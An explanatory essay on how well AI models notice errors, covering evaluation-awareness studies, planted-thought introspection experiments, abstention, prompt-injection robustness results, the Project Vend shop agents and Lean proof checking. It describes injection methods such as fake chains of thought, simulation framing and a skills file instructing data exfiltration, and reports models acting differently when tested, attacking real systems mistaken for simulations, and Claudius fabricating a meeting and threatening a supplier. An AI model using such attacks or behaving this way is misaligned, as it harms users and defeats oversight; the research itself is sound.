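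Researchers have studied tests more than any other odd situation a model can face. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) traces the first reports of it to Claude 3 Opus, which remarked during a retrieval task that something in its material might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

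Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can recognise tests in 2025. According to Li and Ochwang'i, the team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which ones came from tests. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of models carrying out tasks as agents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

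Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 transcripts and 12 models, including several released since the first study. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it came from a test suite or from live use, and its score for that transcript was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.89, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, at 0.76. The newest model in each company's family did best. The two studies used different transcripts, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 is only a rough sign of progress.

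Some of the models' skill at recognising tests depends on surface features. All the models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower means more like real use, these conversations scored an average of 0.155 lower than those by other writers. Which model wrote a conversation should not have affected its score, but it explained about 11 percent of the variation.

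The wording of the question also affected the answers. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but it answered "test" for about 90% or more of the same transcripts when asked about the conversation's origin. So it's hard to say whether GPT-5.4 recognised these as tests.

A direct question also gives the model a large hint. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. But models often raise the possibility themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*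 (2026), gives the same figure.

All of those cases were tests, so the figure is a hit rate. It doesn't measure how often the model suspects a test when a customer asks for help with a spreadsheet. A model that wondered in every conversation whether it was being tested would score 100 percent without being able to tell tests from ordinary use.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. In every model, the classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Anthropic looked for cases where such awareness influenced a decision and found them in 43 percent of transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation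 awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

*Xeno-Interpretability* cites other experiments in which a model's explicit reasoning about being in a test could reduce its covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. This is some evidence that noticing can change what a model does, which the argument from reasoning requires. For safety testers, it also means that good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

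### Noticing planted thoughts

Researchers can also introduce a fault into a model's processing and test whether the model can notice it. Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, whose experiments first appeared in 2025.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. Lindsey recorded these numbers while a model responded to a request to talk about a particular word, then subtracted the average for other words. The result, v, is a list of numbers that roughly represents the concept. Lindsey could then plant the concept by adding v to the model's normal activity h at one layer:

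h′ = h + α · v

Here α sets the strength. The experimenters told the model in the prompt that they might plant a "thought" this way, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the thought before writing the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the thought from its own text.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20 percent of trials at the most effective layer and strength. The released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept, but some unreleased versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals raised many. Planting concepts didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which rules out a general shift towards agreeing.

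The failures resemble the late recognition seen in Go. In one trial with the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. In another, it began a similar denial, wrote the word "amphitheaters", and only then noted that something was odd. At high strengths, the model wrote only about the planted concept.

The 20 percent also depended on a warning that no real attacker would give. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. It said yes in 42 percent of trials with a planted concept, compared with 20 percent of trials without one, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept itself. The 2 in 50 figure is more relevant to blind spots, because a system gets no warning of those either.

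In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity just before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. It seems to have judged whether it had intended the word by comparing it with its earlier internal state. This check would miss a fault that affects both the state and the output, as a learned misjudgement probably does.

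Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) replicated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Detection peaked at 54 percent in Qwen3-235B and 32 percent in Llama 3.1 405B, but fell to around 4 percent at the worst layers. Neither model raised a false alarm, though the control trials numbered only 30 and 50.

Both models sometimes noticed the concept but were much worse at diagnosing it, which required naming it. Qwen named the right concept in at most 14 percent of trials at any layer. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and then fill in a likely word.

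Their other controls weaken even this result. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received a planted thought as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 percent of trials, and in 16 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported thoughts planted in itself more often than either of these at that layer, so some real detection remains after subtracting its tendency to say yes.

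Small models may have no ability to detect planted thoughts beyond a general shift towards answering "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the question about planted thoughts with unrelated questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, planting a concept pushed the answers to both kinds of question towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount.

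Models also make the opposite error of failing to report a signal they have. When Lederman and Mahowald's models wrongly denied a planted thought, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000 times more than in trials without a planted thought, but later layers suppressed this signal. *Latent Introspection* (2026) likewise reports that a 32-billion-parameter model can detect concepts that experimenters planted earlier but were no longer adding when it answered.

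Training can make models much better at detecting tampering. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned for this task, detected 95.5 percent of planted concepts with no false alarms. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes stricter controls for models trained this way, including random noise of the same strength, which the model should ignore, and prompts that name the wrong concept. These results show that a model can learn to detect a known kind of tampering, but not whether it would detect a kind its trainers hadn't anticipated.

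*Can LLMs Introspect?* also questions whether the detection shows that a model represents its own state. The model might only react to an irregularity and then describe the reaction. The difference may not matter much for recovering from errors, because a reaction would be enough to prompt the model to check again. The bigger difficulty is that a blind spot may produce no irregularity, as when KataGo was confident in rings of stones that were going to be captured.

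### Questions that have no answer

A model should also decline to answer some ordinary questions. "How long will the drive take at 60 kilometres an hour?" cannot be answered without the distance. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri (2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets of such questions, including ones with missing details, false premises, outdated information or answers that nobody knows. Larger models were little better at abstaining. Reasoning training made abstention worse by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that this training covers most.

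These results count against the simplest version of the argument that general reasoning lets models notice their own blind spots. A missing distance is much easier to notice than a trap, and a model that checks its work has every opportunity to notice it. However, the tests date from June 2025, and many of the models they used are now out of date.

The way developers reward models may explain the result. Suppose that a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs c points. Then answering pays on average whenever the chance of being right is above

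c / (1 + c).

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and abstaining scores zero, the model should answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it should always guess. Training that rewards correct final answers and scores wrong answers the same as abstentions therefore teaches a model never to abstain. If this explanation is right, reasoning training could make a model better at noticing problems but less likely to act on them.

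*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. They seem to have the information they need to recognise an unsolvable problem, so the failure is in acting on it. This is easier to fix than a real blind spot because developers can change the rewards.

### Games with unexplained rules

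Models have improved far more at adapting to unfamiliar surroundings. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 simple games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how the rules work. People can solve all of the games. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post from that spring, reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, two leading models of the time.

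By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results in two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the other, the software also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses it when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Score with reasoning preserved |
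|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the model had only its notes, raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 24 points. Letting it keep its earlier reasoning added 60 points at medium effort. A model that loses its reasons for trying something has to work out the rules again from the start. OpenAI had already seen this effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6, whose scores tripled when it could keep its reasoning (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

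GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize attributes this partly to how the model turned each game into a short list of logical rules and used its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan moves. KataGo could do nothing like this when it faced a ring of stones. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent in December with its reasoning preserved. The winner of an open competition on the same benchmark scored 72.56 percent.

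This is strong evidence for the later steps of the argument from reasoning. A current model can find out which of its assumptions is wrong, replace it and act on the new one before the game ends, without any change to its weights. But noticing is easy here, because the lack of instructions makes it obvious that the situation is unfamiliar, and a wrong guess about a rule soon produces a result the model didn't predict. Nobody designed these games to confirm a player's mistaken beliefs until it was too late, whereas the attacker in Go chooses moves that do this.

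### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a very good sense that something is wrong may be of little use when real attacks are rare. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 96 percent of attacks but also flags 5 percent of normal inputs. Out of a million inputs, 100 are attacks and 999,900 are normal. The detector catches 96 of the attacks and raises 49,995 false alarms, so the share of its alarms that are right is

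96 / (96 + 49,995) = 0.19 percent,

or about one in 520. Catching every attack would raise this only to 0.20 percent. The false-alarm rate matters far more. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about one normal input in 10,400.

This hypothetical detector is much better than the models in *EvalDetectBench*. If scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 catches only about 54 percent of tests at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Catching 96 percent at that rate would require an AUROC of about 0.99.

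Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to confirm. When a model raises no false alarms in 100 trials, as in Lindsey's experiments, its true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a false alarm.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. If it stops work, users lose one normal task in 20 and will soon switch the detector off. If it only reasons for longer, a false alarm does little harm, and the extra reasoning goes to inputs where attacks are about 19 times as common as among all inputs. A second detector with the same error rates, checking only the flagged inputs, would raise the share of correct alarms to 3.6 percent, and a third would raise it to 41 percent. These figures assume that the detectors make independent mistakes, which copies of one model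 would not.

The calculation also treats the 96 percent detection rate as fixed, but an attacker who can keep trying will look for attacks among the 4 percent that the detector misses. By Tramèr's theorem, reliably detecting small alterations is nearly as hard as classifying the altered inputs correctly.

### Familiar signs of a test and traps without them

Tests are often recognisable by their tidy style, a question whose answer the asker already knows, and a lack of stakes. The questions in *EvalDetectBench* cover these signs, such as whether the phrasing seems spontaneous and whether a wrong answer would harm anyone. Language models have probably read many benchmarks and descriptions of them, so recognising a test may be more like recognising a familiar genre than sensing danger in something new.

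Someone who builds a trap for a particular model has no reason to include any of these signs. An attack hidden in an email can be written like any ordinary email, and the effect of Claude's writing style on the scores suggests that style can easily make a conversation seem real. A model that suspects tests 96 percent of the time could therefore detect novel traps far less often.

The familiar signs can also mislead a model about real situations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that this model often decided, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was attacking were part of a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude was connected to real systems, although its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access.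 An attacker could deliberately give a model the same false information.

A better experiment would use pairs of situations that are identical except that one contains a trap. Researchers would search for traps that fool the model being tested, then count how often its output expresses doubt in each situation. If doubt is equally common with and without a trap, the model is expressing doubt in general rather than detecting the traps.

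Some traps do leave less familiar signs. The attacker in Go, for example, surrounds the ring with a long run of moves that look terrible. A model that writes down rules for an unfamiliar game and checks them against what happens could treat those moves as evidence that its prediction about its opponent had failed. It would then have a reason to examine the ring while it could still be saved, even if it judged the ring to be safe.

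## Deployed systems: prompt injection, long-running agents and machine-checked mathematics

Companies now sell AI agents that read a customer's email, browse the web and run code, so strangers can hide malicious instructions in ordinary emails and web pages. Evidence from these products is more realistic than most of the experiments so far, but it is harder to interpret because a new release usually changes the model, its tools and its safeguards at once.

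### Thinking on and off in the same setting

Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 4.6 resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, and published the results in the model's system card (February 2026). The attacks came from Shade, a program from the security company Gray Swan that revises its attacks as it goes. In a coding setting, no attack succeeded, even with 200 attempts at each goal. In another setting, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards. Single attempts there succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and with 200 attempts at each goal, the attacks achieved 78.6 percent of the goals.

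Extended thinking is Anthropic's name for letting a model write a long chain of thought before it acts. VentureBeat's description of the second result as the same attack moved to a graphical system with extended thinking enabled leaves out much of what differed between the two settings, and makes it sound as if thinking might be to blame. Gray Swan had built a stronger attacker for the graphical test, and the simplified scenarios ensured that the model could always encounter the hidden instructions. The coding result was also zero with thinking switched off.

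The card has a fairer comparison, because Anthropic ran the same tests with extended thinking off and on. Each cell in the table gives the two attack success rates in that order, without extra safeguards. The browser tests used Anthropic's own adaptive attacker.

| Setting | Attempts allowed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 31.6%, 18.3% | 0.7%, 0.3% | 0%, 0% |
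| Coding | 200 | 87.5%, 70.0% | 17.5%, 10.0% | 0%, 0% |
| Graphical interface | 1 | 19.0%, 41.8% | 35.4%, 28.0% | 20.0%, 17.8% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 92.9%, 92.9% | 85.7%, 78.6% | 85.7%, 78.6% |
| Web browser | 10 | 49.4%, 54.2% | 16.2%, 18.8% | 2.8%, 2.1% |

Thinking lowered the attack success rate in nine of the 15 comparisons, raised it in three and made no difference in three. It made Sonnet 4.5 much more resistant in coding but more than doubled the success rate of single attempts against it in the graphical setting. Some of the differences are tiny. The graphical figures for 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, so there were probably 14 goals, and the drop from 85.7 to 78.6 percent would be a drop from 12 goals to 11.

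Opus 4.6 did worse with extended thinking in another of the card's tests, Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The benchmark uses fixed attacks that have already worked against several models. With 100 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 14.8 percent of cases without extended thinking and 21.7 percent with it. Anthropic wrote that thinking had made earlier Claude models more robust, though its own tables contain exceptions, and it had no explanation for the reversal. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios secret, so Anthropic couldn't read what the model had written.

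Given 200 attempts, the older version of the graphical attacker achieved 28.6 percent of its goals against Opus 4.5 and 7.1 percent against Opus 4.6 with thinking off, and none against either model with thinking on. Against the stronger attacker, thinking prevented only one of 14 goals for each model. The numbers are small, but the pattern matches the controlled tests of thinking time, where longer thinking nearly stopped early attacks on o1 but barely slowed an attacker trained against a thinking model.

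Anthropic's safeguards protected Opus 4.6 from prompt injection more than its own thinking did. They are mainly classifiers that look for injected instructions and alert the model. In the graphical setting, thinking alone cut the success rate of single attempts from 20.0 to 17.8 percent, the safeguards alone cut it to 10.0 percent, and both together cut it to 9.7 percent. With 200 attempts, the attacker still achieved eight of the 14 goals against both. The newest safeguards raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real traffic as the previous ones, but in the browser tests they let through attacks in three of 389 scenarios, up from one. That seems a good trade because real attacks are probably rare.

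Replacing the model made an even bigger difference. In the browser tests with thinking off, attacks succeeded in 16.2 percent of scenarios against Opus 4.5 and 2.8 percent against its successor. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of tests on the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attempts against that model in the graphical setting succeeded 0.39 percent of the time without extended thinking and 0.43 percent with it. Both rates are at least 40 times lower than those for Opus 4.6, and thinking made no visible difference. These models became more robust because people found weaknesses in the old ones and built new ones. Judging by these figures, thinking during use contributed only a little.

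The same summary gives a reason for caution about low attack success rates. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 80.4 percent of 148 browser scenarios, whereas the model's own card had reported under 3 percent of 389 scenarios. Both figures are for Opus 4.6 on the same kind of test, so presumably the attacks had become much better. Similarly, each repaired version of KataGo looked safe until someone trained a new attacker.

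Newer models have done better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Both success rates are far below the 54 percent in early browser tests. Even so, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent on similar scenarios, and it can't show how the model would do against future attackers.

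### A competition to fool agents

Companies choose the attackers in their own tests, so a public competition, where hundreds of people choose their own methods, will include some attacks that no company thought of. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded.

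The participants had to make an agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message tells the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model then judged whether the agent's reply revealed any sign of this.

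Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Gemini in every scenario, but against Opus in only 13 of 37. Successes continued at a fairly steady rate as attempts accumulated, so even a 0.5 percent rate means about one success for every 200 attempts. The rates probably overstate the danger of a single attack in ordinary use, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they couldn't adapt to the agent's replies over several turns, as a real attacker sometimes could.

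These figures are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. To be fair to models that can't think, the organisers switched thinking off for all models except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The model with the worst result was one of these three, but it differed from the others in too many ways for its result to be evidence against thinking. General ability didn't predict robustness well either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a hard science test, yet their attack success rates were 8.5 and 4.8 percent. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

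They did compare thinking on and off once, by rerunning 2,449 successful attacks on two versions of Kimi K2. The attacks worked 30 percent of the time on the thinking version and 35 percent of the time on the other. This gap may understate the benefit of thinking, since some of the attacks were collected because they had succeeded against the thinking version. But differences in training may account for part of the gap, as in Young's test of the same pair.

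In the most successful method, the attacker planted a fake chain of thought that looked like the agent's own reasoning and ended with a decision to take the harmful action. This might work because, as Tsui found, models often leave errors in their own text uncorrected. Nobody knows yet whether it works as well on models that are writing a real chain of thought.

Another method was to tell the agent that it was inside a simulation, with a control panel that issued its instructions. One participant used small variations on this text for 63 successful attacks across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Claude models had already attacked real systems that they mistook for simulations, and this attacker induced a similar mistake on purpose. Models from different companies also shared weaknesses. The 44 collected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on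 each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A panel of different models checking each other would therefore stop many crude attacks but perhaps not the best ones.

### A shopkeeper that agreed and then relapsed

An injected instruction does its damage within minutes, whereas an agent that runs for weeks has time to see the results of its mistakes and so should have a better chance of learning from them. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025), a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Staff of Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, did the physical work.

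Customers persuaded Claudius to provide discount codes, and it gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount even though they made up 99 percent of its customers, Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days.

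Claudius needed the employee to point out the problem. It then agreed, explained the problem correctly and chose a sensible remedy, but the remedy didn't last. Its agreement may not have meant much, because Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made Claudius far too ready to grant requests. A model like that will agree with a critic of discounts and then with the next customer who asks for one. When another customer pointed out that Claudius was selling Coke Zero for three dollars beside a fridge that held the same drink for free, it changed nothing.

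Memory was part of the problem. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so Claudius relied on notes, and Anthropic named learning and memory as substantial challenges. A person who has lost money on discounts remembers the lesson without looking it up, whereas Claudius had to find the right note and then give it more weight than the current customer's request.

Claudius also recovered once without understanding what had gone wrong. On 31 March 2025 it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and when a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to look for another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't do this, Claudius tried to email Anthropic's security team many times. It then worked out that it was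 April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with the security team that never took place, in which it learned that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was a person. After offering this explanation, it resumed normal work. A false diagnosis can therefore end an episode while leaving its cause in place. Anthropic said it did not know what had triggered the confusion or how the model had recovered.

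The shop did much better in the following months. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5), customer records, reminders, and a stock system that always showed what the shop had paid for each item. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes required Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery times lengthened, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compared such procedures to institutional memory. They work even if the model doesn't remember the reason for them or suspect an error.

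These changes overlapped, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. Customers also grew tired of pressing for deals, which would have raised profits even if the model had learned nothing.

Supervision by another copy of the model was less successful. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. On some nights the two agents filled their channel with messages about eternal transcendence. Anthropic concluded that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model, and that the shop may have become profitable despite Cash's supervision.

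The two agents also agreed to a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead. Neither saw a problem until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash then cancelled the plan at once. Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, until someone objected. Another employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and it then announced that a colleague called Mihir had won the job itself. People had to take back control. In all of these cases, the models of late 2025 needed someone to tell them what was wrong, though they could recover quickly once told.

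During training, Anthropic observed cases in which Opus 4.6 determined that one answer to a mathematics or science question was correct, then gave another after going back and forth repeatedly in its reasoning. Anthropic called this answer thrashing. The model had already reached the right conclusion but did not act on it, so more time to reflect was not obviously what it needed.

### A checker that does not share the model's judgement

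Mathematics has a kind of check that the shop lacked. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so exactly that a computer can verify every step. Lean rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow, however plausible the proof looks or confident its author is. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains that recent AI has made it practical for ordinary mathematicians to check their own papers this way, which until recently took far too much work.

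On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing both checked and unchecked work, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements.

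The model did not catch the sign error before publication. The later discovery would count as self-correction if the same model found the error on a second pass, but not if a reader reported it. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians and tries to correct errors promptly, which is consistent with either possibility.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. About 45 percent of the 722 manuscripts did. This is only weak evidence that the checked papers are more reliable, because all three withdrawals came from one error, and a manuscript picked at random had about a 55 percent chance of lacking code. A better reason to trust the check is that a sign error makes some later step false, and Lean won't accept that step. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI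 Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that OpenAI's notes accompanying the release warned of possible errors in the results without formal proofs.

Lean tests human proofs in the same way. The chess experts who missed the shorter mate found it only when their first idea no longer worked on the board, and Lean gives mathematicians similar feedback at every step.

Lean does all of the noticing and helps with diagnosis by reporting where the proof fails. To recover, the model still has to find a repair, which current models do well. A second model with the same training may share the first one's blind spots, but Lean's check doesn't depend on whether a proof looks right, so it rejects an invalid proof even if every model finds it convincing.

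### What a formal check leaves to judgement

Lean only verifies that a proof establishes the statement in the code. It can't tell whether that statement is the one the author meant. Xena illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

for all natural numbers a, b and c and every n of at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

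People would notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the code excluded zero but covered only values of n divisible by four. Fermat could prove that case. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think it had verified the whole theorem.

Similar mismatches are common in practice. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Xena had no reason to expect that the rest would fail closer inspection, but people had not yet inspected many of the papers that closely.

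Checking a formal proof can take people a lot of work. In 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. According to Xena, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the classification's exceptional cases. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof went through, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. Running the computer check can also be hard. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines, and Xena's author ran out of memory before Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

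The checker can have faults too. Lean has had the kind of bug that could let a false proof through, and training that rewards a model for accepted proofs also rewards it for exploiting any such bug. Training a model against an outside check makes that check a target, as KataGo was for the ring attacker. But a proof checker is small and exact compared with a neural network, so people can repair a fault once and be reasonably sure it is gone.

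Most of what agents do can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. No program can verify that a discount is wise or that an email is honest, but partial checks exist. A rule that blocks any sale below cost would have prevented Claudius's losses on tungsten cubes, but not the onion contract. Anthropic kept another check in place throughout by giving Claudius no way to pay for purchases without a person. For prompt injection, Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from deciding its next action, and such limits hold even when the model has been completely fooled.

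A security boundary protects a system only as well as its designers specified it. VentureBeat describes an attack that security researchers at PromptArmor demonstrated in early 2026 on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that works with the files on a user's computer. The product blocked connections to most internet addresses but allowed Anthropic's own. In a file that looked like a harmless set of skills for the agent, PromptArmor hid instructions for Claude to send the user's confidential files out through the permitted address. The attack worked on Claude Haiku and on Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. The block worked as specified, so the fault was in the specification, as it is when a proof is valid but proves the wrong theorem.
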